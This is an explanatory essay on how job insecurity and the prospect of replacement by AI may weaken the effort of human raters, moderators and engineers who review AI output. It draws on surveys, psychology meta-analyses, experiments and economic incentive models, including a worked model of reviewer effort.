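# Job insecurity and the motivation of human reviewers of AI

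## Who checks AI, and why checking can threaten the checker's job

Human review is one of the main safeguards on AI systems. A reviewer is anyone who checks a system's output and can approve, correct, reject or report it. Technology companies employ reviewers, directly or through contractors, to rate chatbot answers, moderate social media posts and vet software, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. Some reviewers expect the system they review, or a later one that learns from their corrections, to take over their work. If that expectation makes them check worse, the companies that automate fastest would also get the poorest checks on the work they automate.

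### The people who check

Raters and annotators work on the model itself. They score its answers, pick the better of two, label data, write the answer it should have given, or try to provoke a harmful one. Most work for contractors. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The respondents named 28 vendors as employers, had been with their current one for a median of a year, and earned a median of $15 an hour. A better-paid tier includes corporate professionals going through layoffs, underemployed writers and people with new advanced degrees, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), as well as reporters, according to the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*.

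Content moderators decide whether a post breaks a platform's rules. Many of them work for contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the firms that supply Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Moderators review AI only when an AI system makes the first decision and they confirm it or hear the appeal. Even before AI makes those first decisions, RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) notes, it learns to filter content from the decisions of moderators at companies such as TikTok and Meta.

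A third group works inside the companies. Engineers review proposed software changes before they go live, and AI now writes a good part of those changes. Product-risk staff check new features before launch for legal, ethical, privacy and cybersecurity problems. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, says this work needs expertise across several disciplines and a sense of who will use the product. Safety staff test the models. These people usually know more about the system than a contractor does, and they have someone to tell when they find a fault, but they also have better jobs to lose.

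### From correction to replacement

The evaluation system described in *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026) illustrates how a reviewer's corrections could lead to the loss of the reviewer's job. An application produces a response, and a large language model acting as a judge proposes a label for it. A human reviewer then picks a label from the scoring guide. (The designers removed the option of simply approving the judge's label because people tend to accept such suggestions without scrutiny.) The system tests its automated judges against the human labels, and only judges that reach a set threshold count toward the automated score. In a large evaluation, people may label only a subset of the responses, so a judge that has passed the test can score responses that no person has read. *Project Kaleidoscope* presents this as quality control, which it is, but the reviewer's labels also qualify the machine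 to do the reviewer's task.

Corrections can also serve as training material. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) reports a training set of about 4,000 videos, each with captions covering five aspects such as motion and camera work. People scored and critiqued a draft caption, which was then revised, usually in one round. The critiques averaged between 27 and 63 words depending on the aspect, so the training set included the reasons for corrections as well as the corrections themselves.

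The last step, from a better automated reviewer to fewer human ones, depends on the employer rather than the technology. If checking becomes cheaper, an employer can do the same amount with fewer people or far more with the same people.

Meta's content reviewers have helped train the systems that are taking over their work. The company trains its moderation models on reviewers' past decisions, according to The Decoder, which also reported layoffs, especially among external contractors. Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy the new systems once they consistently beat its current methods, and would then rely less on outside vendors. It said that in one early test, the AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams while making over 60% fewer mistakes. Citing the Financial Times, heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*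 reported that language models had already taken over half of human review requests, with 90% planned for some types of content by the end of 2026. Meta said people would still make the riskiest decisions, including those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement.

In May 2025 WYSU (2025), a public radio station, carried an NPR report on internal Meta documents that set out a plan to automate up to 90% of product-risk assessments. By October the company had dismissed more than 100 risk staff, as The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025) reports. AI would review low-risk updates, with people auditing afterwards, and staff would still review anything high-risk or novel. Reviewers were therefore replaced, but it is less clear whether their own corrections drove this. Meta's chief privacy officer described a move from "bespoke, manual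 reviews" to a standard automated process, and a company can write standard rules without learning from past verdicts.

Meta planned to replace many of its staff with AI but dropped part of the plan. Early in 2026 its leadership drew up Project OT, a reorganization around AI agents in which some teams might shrink by 60%. *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026) describes how the company cancelled the second wave of layoffs when the agents underdelivered. InternetUA's *Цукерберг хотів скоротити 60% працівників Meta і замінити їх ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Reuters investigation behind the story, reports that Meta cut about 10% of its staff in May. Employees had become convinced that the company was preparing to replace them, and they particularly resented software that was to track their keystrokes and mouse movements to train agents. Changes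 to the company's internal code rose 220% in a year, while new or updated features reaching users rose 36% and major technical incidents and possible data leaks rose 40%. Code reviewers therefore seem to have had much more to check, and more going wrong, while many staff expected to lose their jobs by November.

The belief that they are training AI to replace them is fairly common among raters, and it can affect their motivation whether or not it is correct. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 36% thought they were training AI to replace their own jobs, and 52% thought they were training it to replace other people's. One trainer in Texas said they had "rated AI tasks that were literally about rating AI tasks." In the Irish Examiner's *AI bots trained to replace humans won't keep children safe online*, a former annotator on Meta work said that such workers train bots that will "eventually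 take your job." But a senior rater in the union survey thought AI could never truly replace their skills. The organizers recruited through union members, social media and worker networks, which probably drew in people with grievances, so the 36% figure is a poor guide to raters as a whole.

### Errors, effort and insecurity

A reviewer can make a miss, by approving a faulty output, or a false alarm, by rejecting or flagging a sound one. The two errors need separate counts because overall accuracy can hide both. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are faulty. A reviewer who approves everything unread makes 20 misses and no false alarms, and is right 98% of the time. A careful reviewer who catches 15 of the 20 faults but rejects 10 sound outputs is right 98.5% of the time.

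They differ in checking effort, the attention a reviewer gives to each item. An employer can time a reviewer and count verdicts, but it usually cannot see whether the reviewer was thinking. Small changes in the work can affect effort, missed errors and wrong corrections. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports an experiment in which people checked labels suggested by an AI system. Some of them had to type the right answer whenever they marked a label wrong. They made fewer corrections than the others, missed more wrong labels and wrongly changed fewer right ones, and were slightly more accurate overall (68% against 66%).

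Job insecurity is a worker's perception that they may lose their job, or features of it they value, against their will. Psychologists call the prospect of losing the job itself quantitative insecurity, and the prospect of keeping it in a worse form qualitative insecurity. Reviewers can face qualitative insecurity without fearing that they will lose their jobs. Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer at Accenture on Google projects, told the union's researchers that since AI tools arrived, writers seemed to spend a quarter of their day answering client complaints about quality errors, which included searching version histories to prove that the tool had introduced them.

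Believing that a job will go is also different from worrying about it. A rater with a better offer may be certain of losing the job and not mind, while one who is behind on the rent may worry a lot about a small chance of losing it. The 36% in the union survey measures belief. Replacement threat is job insecurity that comes from the system under review or from a system that learns from the reviewer's work. A moderator who fears that the contract will move to a cheaper country is insecure but does not face replacement threat.

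### What oversight requires of the overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer a way to locate the problem. The paper combines psychology, law, philosophy and computer science, and its argument is conceptual, with no experiment behind it. It takes the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and holds that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions hold:

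- **Causal power:** the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does nothing fails this condition.
- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation to recognize a risk and to know what would reduce it.
- **Self-control:** the person can choose a course of action and follow it through, which exhaustion or mind-numbing work may prevent.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to reduce the risk and gives proper weight to the interests of users and others.

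On this account, an overseer who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible, but the oversight is effective only if the overseer also has fitting intentions. All of these are matters of degree.

The threat of replacement mainly affects a reviewer's intentions. A moderator who learns that their contract is ending still has the same tools and guidelines. Worry may well reduce their concentration, which is a matter of self-control, but the more distinctive change is in how much they want to do the job properly. Sterz and colleagues make the general point that someone unwilling to make the necessary effort is not effective, even if everything else is in place. They give lack of motivation and conflicting interests as examples of how this happens.

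Job insecurity is not among the sixteen factors that the paper lists as helping or hindering oversight, but two of them are closely related, and one of these is job design. The paper draws on a standard model from work psychology in which variety, a whole and recognizable task, a sense that the task matters, autonomy and feedback all promote motivation. Badly designed jobs can lead people to neglect their duties or work against them. In the paper's two examples, an overseer may stop trying to stay informed, or may override outputs on purpose to feel needed. The first behavior would produce misses and the second would produce false alarms, so a demoralized reviewer is not necessarily lenient.

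The other is role conflict, the only factor of the sixteen that the paper connects to intentions alone. Its example is a human resources manager who must both guard against unfair hiring recommendations and invite only the best candidates. The manager can't do both when the only way to correct unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper. A reviewer under replacement threat instead has a conflict between a duty to correct the system well and a private interest in the system not improving. Economists have modelled the position of experts who train their own replacements. The comparison with role conflict is useful but imperfect, because a reviewer can hardly ask a supervisor whether the wish to stay employed should come before the duty, as someone with two conflicting duties could.

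Sterz and colleagues compared their conditions with the text of the AI Act and found provisions that match the first three, including provisions on the power to override an output and the training to understand it. They found little that directly corresponds to fitting intentions, because the Act governs conduct rather than motives. An employer could plausibly meet its requirements with a trained, well-equipped reviewer who no longer cares about doing the job well.

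### Other reasons for poor checking

Boredom can undermine checking even when nobody's job is at risk. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) links overseers' fitting intentions to motivation and work design. In a workshop, 12 students and researchers with grading experience had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had marked 82 student answers. Most began by regrading every answer themselves, which they found inefficient and frustrating. Some felt useless, bored or tired, although their livelihoods did not depend on the AI system. One participant, who aimed to stop the AI from wrongly failing anyone, had a better experience than the rest of the group.

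Reviewers also miss errors because they trust the AI too much, and this trust grows as the AI gets better. People who work with a reliable system start to rely on its output instead of checking for themselves, which psychologists call automation bias. The habit sets in if nothing goes wrong for a while. Overload is another cause. Among the data workers surveyed by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 69% had to meet average times per task, and more than half of those thought the times were often too short for accurate work. Pay was low, and only 13% said they were never given tasks they weren't adequately trained for.

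These causes tend to affect the same people at the same time as the threat of replacement, which makes the threat's own effect hard to isolate. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, relays complaints from Meta employees about "skeleton teams," some with half their former staff. If the remaining moderators now miss more violations, the cause could be fear or simply the number of posts per person. (Meta disputes the general picture and says its AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans and find 10% more violations.) An improving model creates the same problem, since it makes replacement more likely and also gives reviewers better reason to trust it. To separate the causes, a researcher would have to change how secure reviewers believe their jobs are while holding pay, workload and the AI's error rate fixed.

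Even then, the effect of threatened job loss would be hard to isolate, because the threat acts partly through some of the other possible causes, such as time pressure. One rater in the union survey recalled a manager warning the team to work faster or lose their jobs. If raters rushed because of that warning, a study that statistically controlled for time pressure would remove part of the effect it was trying to measure.

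Resentment of AI does not necessarily make reviewers careless. In *Bias in the Loop*, the annotators who liked AI least were more accurate, mainly because they let fewer of its errors through. A reviewer who expects to lose a job to AI may well come to like it less, and could then check its output more critically. But disliking AI is different from fearing it, and more than half of the annotators never answered the questions about their attitudes.

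## What job insecurity does to the quality of work in general

Psychologists have published studies of job insecurity and work performance since 1990. The studies cover employees such as factory workers, teachers and bank staff, so they offer only indirect evidence about the checking of AI. Muñoz Medina, López Bohle and colleagues (2023), in *The relationship between job insecurity and employee performance*, reviewed 81 of these studies and called the results "mixed and inconclusive". One reason is that there are good grounds for expecting insecurity to make people work worse, and also for expecting it to make them work harder.

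### Why insecurity might harm work, or improve it

Stress theories predict that job insecurity harms work because worrying about losing a job takes attention and energy away from doing it. The worry is hard to put aside because the worker often doesn't know when the loss will come or what would prevent it. According to threat-rigidity theory, people under threat also concentrate on the most obvious cues and take in less information overall. A reviewer in this state wants to do the job well but is less able to, and might miss a wrong drug dose in a plausible chatbot answer while still catching an answer that contains a slur.

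Exchange theories also predict harm, but through resentment. Many employees believe in an unwritten bargain in which they do good work and the employer keeps them on. If the employer seems to break it, they may feel entitled to do less. Heinz, Jeworrek and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Indirect Effects of Unfair Employer Behavior on Worker Productivity*, tested this idea with 195 workers in a call center. When the employer unfairly dismissed some workers, the output of those who stayed fell by 12%. They had no career there to protect, so the drop looks like a response to the unfairness itself. A reviewer who reacts this way is able to check outputs properly but chooses to approve more of them after a glance.

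The third theory, job preservation, predicts an improvement. Workers who think good performance will save their jobs put more effort into their work, especially where a supervisor can see it. The effect on checking depends on what the employer measures. Reviewers have a reason to speed up if their manager counts verdicts per hour, and a reason to be careful if the manager rechecks a sample.

The evidence suggests that this third effect is limited to certain people. For *Job preservation efforts* (2019), Koen, Low and Van Vianen surveyed 103 employees, most of them technicians, at a Dutch public transport company that was reorganizing after government cuts. Supervisors rated the employees' performance. More insecure employees got better ratings only if they took little satisfaction in the work itself, or if they thought the company rewarded effort unfairly. Both results are uncertain, because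 the researchers had predicted the reverse for fairness, and the finding about satisfaction disappeared when employees rated themselves. If the finding about satisfaction holds, threatening reviewers' jobs does not improve the work of those who already care about doing it well.

For job preservation to motivate better work, people must also believe that better work makes dismissal less likely. A reviewer competing for one of a few remaining posts may well believe this, but one whose whole team will be dismissed once the AI system is good enough has little reason to. Reviewers threatened with replacement by AI are often in the second position.

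### What the surveys show

*A Meta-Analysis of Job Insecurity and Employee Performance* (Sverke, Låstad and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 106 studies, which covered 50,928 people in 33 countries. All the studies used questionnaires, and the meta-analysis counted only insecurity about losing the job, not fears that the job would get worse. It reports correlations, which run from −1 to 1, where zero means that two things are unrelated.

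| Kind of performance | Samples | People | Correlation with job insecurity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance (the core duties of the job) | 53 | 21,461 | −0.14 | −0.17 to −0.11 |
| Contextual performance (helping colleagues, sharing information) | 37 | 11,031 | −0.14 | −0.19 to −0.10 |
| Safety performance (following safety rules, avoiding risks) | 31 | 18,680 | −0.16 | −0.21 to −0.10 |
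| Counterproductive behavior (theft, lateness, negligence) | 19 | 7,219 | 0.11 | 0.03 to 0.19 |
| Creativity | 10 | 5,964 | −0.10 | −0.21 to 0.01 |

On average, workers with more job insecurity do their core tasks a little worse, follow safety rules a little less and misbehave a little more. The link with creativity is not distinguishable from zero, perhaps because only ten samples measured it.

These relationships are weak. A correlation of −0.16 means that 2.6% of the variation in one measure (the square of the correlation) goes along with variation in the other. If we split workers into a more insecure half and a more secure half, and both measures follow a bell curve, about 45% of the insecure half and 55% of the secure half would score above the median on safe behavior, compared with 50% of each if insecurity and safety were unrelated. An employer could not use insecurity to identify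 careless individuals. But if insecurity causes the difference, it could still let through many extra errors in a system that depends on millions of human checks.

Workplaces also differ widely from the averages. Sverke and colleagues estimate that, once they correct for imprecise questionnaires, 80% of the true correlations with safety performance lie between −0.43 and 0.06. So insecure workers are much less careful than their secure colleagues in some workplaces and no less careful in others. The differences between countries are hard to explain. Insecurity had almost no relation to task performance in Scandinavia (−0.04) and a stronger one in Southern Europe (−0.20), which fits the idea that a good welfare state makes losing a job less frightening. But for safety the order was reversed, with −0.20 in Scandinavia and −0.05 in Southern Europe. Each of these four figures comes from only three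 samples.

### Why the surveys cannot settle the cause

Most of the studies were cross-sectional, meaning they measured insecurity and performance at the same time, so a correlation between the two could have several causes. Insecurity may make people work worse, but people who work badly also have good reason to fear for their jobs. A failing company may both lay people off and neglect its safety training. A person in a bleak mood may also give gloomy answers to every question, including those about their own work.

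Sverke and colleagues could partly test the last of these explanations. The correlation between job insecurity and task performance was −0.15 when workers rated themselves and −0.09 when supervisors rated them, so gloomy answers may account for some of the relationship but probably not all of it. Supervisors, however, may not notice a drop in care at all.

Longitudinal studies, which measure insecurity first and performance later, better show which comes first. Across ten such samples, the average correlation between insecurity and task performance was −0.04, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.02, so it is not distinguishable from zero. Sverke and colleagues suggest that insecurity may disrupt people's core work for a while without lasting effects, since they have to keep doing that work to keep the job. It is also possible that much of the cross-sectional correlation had other causes. Insecurity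 did correlate with later counterproductive behavior (0.16), but only three samples tested this. There were too few longitudinal studies of safety performance to test the relationship. That gap matters because safety performance has the strongest correlation in the table and is arguably the closest of the five outcomes to careful checking.

### Experiments with the threat of layoffs

An experimenter can avoid these problems by choosing at random who is made to feel insecure. Tahira Probst, a psychologist at Washington State University, has done this by threatening volunteers with layoffs from simulated jobs.

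In an experiment published in 2002, Probst measured safety and quality separately. Probst's *Safety and Insecurity* briefly reports that people under threat of layoff broke more safety rules than secure people did and produced lower-quality work. They seem to have put their effort into production instead. This pattern would be worrying in a reviewer, since a manager who looked only at the amount of work done would think the threat had helped.

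In a second experiment, reported in *Productivity, counterproductive and creativity* (2007), Probst, Stewart and colleagues gave 104 students, with an average age of 30, a task that resembles review. Washington State Magazine's *Closing minds* (2009) describes the procedure. The students worked as copy editors for an imaginary newspaper and earned tickets for good work in a lottery with a cash prize. Halfway through the two-hour session, some of them received an urgent memo saying that half of the staff would be laid off based on performance. Those laid off would have to hand back their tickets and do paperwork for the rest of the session.

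The threatened editors became more productive, but they did worse on a puzzle that they had been told had no bearing on their jobs. They had to use a box of tacks to fix a candle to a wall so that no wax dripped on the floor. (The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle in it.) In the threatened group, 55% failed to solve the puzzle, compared with 35% of the others. If the groups were the same size, that is a difference of about ten people, which is only just statistically significant.

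The productivity result is evidence for job preservation, but it came from the conditions that suit that theory best, because the threat was immediate and better work could avert it. Higher productivity also does not show that the editing was more careful, since an editor can get through more text while overlooking more mistakes. The puzzle measures an ability that a reviewer needs occasionally, when an AI system makes a kind of error the guidelines do not describe. The stakes were only an afternoon's lottery tickets, and someone who has spent months expecting to be replaced may react quite differently.

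Both experiments have been influential. In *Impact of job insecurity on job performance introduction*, De Cuyper, Schreurs and colleagues (2020) point out that few studies find that insecurity improves performance, but those that do, such as Probst's, attract a lot of attention. They suspect that employers find the idea comforting.

Probst argues in *Safety and Insecurity* that workers who feel their jobs are threatened look for signs of what their employer values and do more of that, so they may neglect safety if production seems to matter more. Probst surveyed 136 production workers at an American manufacturer, who thought that meeting production schedules mattered more to the company than following safety rules (4.3 against 3.6 on a five-point scale). Among workers who saw the company as weak on safety, the more insecure ones reported following the rules less and having more accidents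 and near misses. These relationships were weaker among workers who saw it as strong on safety. Probst also discusses an earlier study of 161 workers at a glass manufacturer, where insecure workers behaved more safely and the company had been running safety campaigns and new training. Probst's survey supports the explanation but does not prove it, because it is cross-sectional and relies on workers' own reports, and insecure workers may not report every accident.

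### Whether more insecurity makes things worse

A correlation describes a straight-line relationship, but the theories allow for a curved one between job insecurity and the quality of work. As insecurity grows, workers might first put in less effort and then work harder once the threat to their jobs is serious, or they might work harder first and then put in less effort.

In *Does a stick work?*, a meta-analysis of more than a hundred studies, Jiang, Lawrence and Xu (2022) found that task performance falls as job insecurity rises from a low level, but begins to rise again past a certain point. Extra work that benefits the organization, such as unpaid meetings and overtime, follows the same pattern. Creativity and helping colleagues decline and then level off. Safety behavior falls linearly, while behavior that harms the organization rises linearly.

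Task performance does recover, but only slightly. In *Is job insecurity really the great motivator some managers believe it is?*, an article for general readers, Jiang (2022) calls the motivating effects "very weak" and says they have few practical implications. Jiang also notes that the extra work that recovers is the kind managers can see, which job preservation would predict. If managers rarely watch people follow safety procedures, this would also explain why safety behavior does not recover.

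*Layoffs, job insecurity, and survivors' work effort* (Brockner, Grover and colleagues, 1992), a much older field study, found a curve of the opposite shape among employees who had kept their jobs through a layoff. Those with moderate insecurity worked harder than those with very little or a great deal, particularly among people who badly needed the income. This is probably because people who feel safe see no need for extra effort, while people who expect to lose their jobs anyway doubt it would help.

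The meta-analysis rests on far more data, so its curve is the better guide to employees in general. But Brockner and colleagues' result may be more relevant to replacement threat, because the upturn in the meta-analysis presumably comes from people who think they can still keep their jobs. A rater earning $15 an hour may be convinced that the next model will do the rating. That person needs the income but has no obvious way to keep it by rating better, and so seems more likely to be on the falling side of the 1992 curve. This is an inference from one study of layoff survivors, none of whom expected to be replaced by something they were checking.

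### Is checking AI more like output or like safety?

If checking AI resembles ordinary task performance, severe job insecurity does little harm and may even help slightly, but if it resembles safety behavior, any increase in insecurity makes reviewers less careful.

Reviewing AI output is task performance by the usual definition, at least for raters and moderators, whose job descriptions include little else. For an engineer who reviews code between other duties, it is closer to a safety procedure, because it slows down the work the engineer gets credit for. But the job description may matter less than what a supervisor can observe. Following a safety rule takes time, and skipping it usually has no visible result because most days pass without an accident. Similarly, when faults are rare, a reviewer who approves everything unread will look fast and accurate until one of the faults causes trouble.

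Job insecurity should therefore affect the number of verdicts, which is visible, as it affects task output, and the care behind each verdict, which is mostly invisible, as it affects safety. If so, a reviewer who badly fears losing the job would keep up the pace, or increase it, and miss more errors. Probst's 2002 experiment found much the same combination in a different task.

The comparison with safety is imperfect in two ways, which have opposite implications. First, many safety rules protect the worker who follows them, as goggles do, whereas a reviewer who misses a wrong drug dose endangers someone else. Reviewers thus have less selfish reason to be careful, and insecurity might reduce their care by more than the safety studies suggest. Second, AI review leaves a record. An employer can have a second person recheck a sample of verdicts, or look up who approved code that later failed.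 Where reviewers expect these checks, their care becomes partly visible, which would make them more like the workers at the glass manufacturer.

An early meta-analysis, *No security* (2002), found that insecurity harmed the behavior of manual workers more than that of non-manual workers. Reviewing is non-manual work, while much of the research on safety comes from factories, so the effect on reviewers may be weaker than the figure of −0.16 suggests.

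### A direct test of error checking

*Human Error* (Roll, Siu and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people who feel insecure in their jobs are worse at finding errors. The 148 participants worked in state-owned banks, hospitals and schools in Shanghai. Each compared 12 customer orders from an invented online shop with their receipts and marked whether each detail matched, with a minute and 45 seconds for each pair. Half of the orders contained errors, ten in all, such as two swapped digits in a number. Afterwards, the participants filled in questionnaires about job insecurity and burnout, a state of exhaustion and cynicism about work.

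The task was hard, and people missed 54% of the errors on average. They marked correct details as wrong less than 2% of the time, so the study provides no useful evidence about false alarms. People who felt less secure in their jobs did not miss significantly more errors. The correlation with misses was 0.10 for fear of losing the job and 0.03 for fear of the job getting worse.

Roll and colleagues found an indirect relationship between job insecurity and missed errors. Insecure people were more burnt out, and burnt-out people missed slightly more errors. Through burnout, each extra point on a six-point scale of insecurity about losing the job went with a miss rate 1.3 percentage points higher. They conclude that insecurity leads to missed errors by way of burnout. But the rest of the relationship ran the other way, though not significantly, and roughly canceled the indirect part. All the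 measurements also come from a single session, so it's equally possible that burnout makes people feel insecure. The study is therefore weak evidence that insecure people check worse.

The study is more useful as a test of the theory that insecurity affects work through stress. Participants did the checking after working hours, for about $12, for researchers who promised them anonymity, so they could not punish their employer by being careless or save their jobs by being careful. That leaves stress as the main way insecurity could have affected the results, and its effect, if there was one, was small. Most participants were not very insecure, though, averaging about 2 on the six-point scale, so the study doesn't show what severe worry would do. If the threat of replacement has a large effect on reviewers, it is probably by changing what they are willing to do, which this design could not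 detect.

### How far the findings apply to replacement by AI

Most of the people in these studies had jobs they expected to keep, which is not true of many AI raters. De Cuyper and colleagues describe a representative survey of Dutch workers in which insecurity was associated with slightly worse performance overall. The relationship was strongest among the self-employed and almost absent among temporary agency and on-call workers. One explanation is that agency workers never expected security, so they don't feel that anyone has broken a promise to them. If that is right, the standard findings apply better to a company's own engineers and risk staff than to raters on short contracts. Freelance raters are hard to classify because they are self-employed on paper but may expect as little security as agency workers.

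Replacement by AI also tends to threaten a whole team at once, and a shared threat may affect people differently from an individual one. *Job insecurity and employee performance* (2022) covers 403 employees in 53 teams. Supervisors rated the more insecure teams higher for adapting to change and showing initiative, but not for their core tasks. Within a team, people who felt less secure than their colleagues rated their own adaptability and core work lower. So a team of moderators who all expect to lose their jobs might seem more adaptable and proactive to a manager without moderating any better.

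The threat probably matters more when it is near. In *Working Hard or Hardly Working?*, Shoss, Su and colleagues (2023) found in two studies that insecure employees act strategically when they think they will soon lose their jobs, and that what they do is rarely in the organization's best interest. The researchers examined strategies such as flattering the boss and hiding knowledge from colleagues. Reviewers who have been given a date for the switch to AI would fit this description better than those who have only a general sense that their work won't last.

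The largest gap is in how researchers measure insecurity. A typical questionnaire item, from the study by Koen and colleagues, asks employees how far they agree that they might have to leave their job within a year. Someone could agree because of a merger, a budget cut, a quarrel with a manager or a new AI system. The cause may not matter much for most purposes, but it matters for reviewers because it determines whether good work offers any protection. The best workers may keep their jobs in a budget cut, but good work may not help when the threat is the AI system under review. If that system learns from corrections, good work may even lead to reviewers losing their jobs sooner.

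Studying insecurity in automated workplaces does not solve this problem by itself. *The Impact of Job Insecurity on Organisational Citizenship Behaviour and Task Performance*, for example, studies furniture companies that use robots and starts from the worry that machines will replace people. But unlike a furniture worker, a reviewer decides whether the machine's work is good enough. Researchers would need to use a questionnaire to ask reviewers what they expect to replace them and how soon, whether they think careful work would delay their replacement, and whether they believe the system is learning from their corrections. They would then need to compare the answers with counts of misses and false alarms, because a reviewer who has stopped reading carefully cannot easily tell how many errors got through.

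## How much effort a reviewer has reason to make

Audits seldom expose a reviewer who approves everything without reading it, because the AI is usually right. Suppose a moderator checks 200 AI decisions a day, 1% of them are wrong, and a manager rechecks one decision in twenty. The manager will find a wrong decision about once every ten working days.

Economists call this moral hazard. The employer wants effort but can observe only results, so it has to reward results. That works poorly when results hardly depend on effort.

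### Why paying for accuracy stops working

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) models how much effort a reviewer puts into checking an AI system's answers. The AI gives a wrong answer with probability p. The reviewer chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1, and each extra bit of effort is at least as burdensome as the last. When the AI is wrong, the reviewer notices and corrects the answer with probability q(e), which rises with effort. The final answer is therefore right with probability 1 − p(1 − q(e)).

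If p is 5%, a reviewer who does nothing is right 95% of the time and a perfect one is right 100% of the time. If p is 1%, the reviewer who does nothing is right 99% of the time. An employer that pays a dollar for each correct answer is then offering an average of one cent extra for reading an item properly. To keep the reward for effort constant as p falls, the employer has to raise the rate in proportion to 1/p.

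The first theorem is that if pay is linear in the number of correct answers and the reviewer is indifferent to risk, expected pay per item must be at least C/p, where p is the AI's error rate and C is a constant that depends on how much effort the employer wants. This minimum is five times as high at an error rate of 1% as at 5%, and fifty times as high at 0.1%. The same accuracy pay therefore buys less checking as the AI's errors become rarer, an effect called incentive collapse.

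The result generalizes earlier work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School, who in 2025 called the problem the human-AI contracting paradox. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When better AI makes oversight harder* lists ways a rational company might respond: delaying adoption of the AI, running it unsupervised and accepting the occasional failure, or even preferring a less reliable system because people stay alert when they use it.

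An employer could try a cleverer rule, such as a large bonus above some accuracy threshold, random spot checks, or pay that depends on agreement with other reviewers. The second theorem covers all of these, as long as more correct answers never reduce the pay. For a reviewer who is indifferent to risk, the minimum becomes C·log(1/p), which still grows without limit as p falls to zero, but far more slowly. As the error rate falls from 5% to 1%, log(1/p) rises by about half, from 3.0 to 4.6. If each extra dollar matters less to the reviewer than the last, the minimum rises faster. It is then μ⁻¹(C·log(1/p)), where μ gives the value the reviewer puts on an amount of money.

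The proof starts from the reward for a little more effort, which is p times the steepness of the pay rule at the reviewer's current accuracy. To offset a shrinking p, the pay rule must become increasingly steep as accuracy approaches 100%, and if it steepens at the required rate, pay has no upper limit.

The proof assumes a single pay rule that has to keep working however good the AI becomes. An employer that rewrites the rule as the AI improves could do better, at least on paper. It could pay only for flawless batches, and make the batches longer as errors become rarer. But someone would then have to establish the right answer to every item in a batch of hundreds, which is the work the employer hired the reviewer to do. (Yin and colleagues propose a different remedy, which is to plant known errors, or sentinel items, and reward reviewers for catching those.)

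These theorems assume that reviewers know the AI's error rate and care only about money and ease. The paper's experiments also assume that annotators respond to pay this way, so they don't test whether real annotators do. Many real reviewers presumably check more carefully than the theorems predict because they would be ashamed not to.

Many raters earn the same hourly wage whether or not they catch a fault. Apart from conscience, their main reason to check properly is that a manager might find a serious fault they missed and dismiss them. How much that worries them depends on how much the job is worth to them, and so on how long they expect it to last.

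### Adding the threat of replacement

A small model with invented numbers can illustrate how the threat of being replaced affects this calculation. Nobody has fitted the model to data.

The AI again makes errors with probability p. The reviewer catches an error with probability e, which takes e²/2 in effort per item. The employer audits a share a of the items. If an audited item contains an error, a reviewer who caught it earns a bonus b, and a reviewer who missed it loses the job with probability d. The job is worth V to the reviewer, but with probability h automation will end it however well the reviewer works.

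Effort only pays off on items that are both faulty and audited, which are a share p·a of the total. On those items, catching the fault earns b and avoids a probability d of dismissal. Dismissal costs the reviewer (1 − h)V on average and not the full V, because with probability h the job was going to disappear regardless. The reviewer does best by raising effort until the cost of a little more equals the expected gain, which happens at

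e* = p·a·[b + d(1 − h)V]

or at 1 if the formula gives more than that. The table uses a = 0.2, b = 10, d = 0.5 and V = 140. A 50% chance of dismissal for one miss is harsh, but d and V matter only through their product, so a 1% chance of losing a job worth 7,000 would give the same results.

| AI error rate (p) | Chance that automation ends the job anyway (h) | Checking effort (e) | Faults approved per 1,000 outputs |
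|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.80 | 10.0 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.45 | 27.5 |
| 5% | 0.9 | 0.17 | 41.5 |
| 1% | 0 | 0.16 | 8.4 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 0.09 | 9.1 |
| 1% | 0.9 | 0.03 | 9.7 |

With an error rate of 5%, a reviewer who is almost sure of being replaced makes about a fifth as much effort as a secure one and misses about four times as many faults. Dismissal is a weak punishment for someone who expects to lose the job soon, so effort falls even if the reviewer is not anxious or resentful. To restore effort to 0.80, the employer would have to raise the bonus from 10 to 73, or audit 94% of the items instead of 20%.

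But a better AI reduces effort by about as much, even when the reviewer's job is safe. When the AI's error rate drops from 5% to 1%, effort falls from 0.80 to 0.16. The AI makes 80% fewer errors, but the number that get past the reviewer falls by only 16%, from 10 per 1,000 to 8.4. At an error rate of 3%, effort is 0.48 and 15.6 errors per 1,000 get through, which is more than at either 5% or 1%.

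The model leaves out conscience. Suppose the reviewer values catching any fault at 4, whether or not anyone audits the item. At an error rate of 5%, this adds 0.20 to effort, raising it from 0.17 to 0.37 for a reviewer who is almost sure of being replaced. A value of 4 is less than half the bonus, but it has a larger effect because it applies to every item, while the bonus applies to one in five. Conscience still doesn't protect against rare errors, since even a reviewer who cares about catching faults has less reason to look hard when there are hardly any.

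The model also leaves out reputation. A contractor who hopes for another project from the same vendor has something to lose even after the current one ends. The model doesn't account for false alarms either, although a bonus for caught faults gives reviewers a reason to report faults that aren't there.

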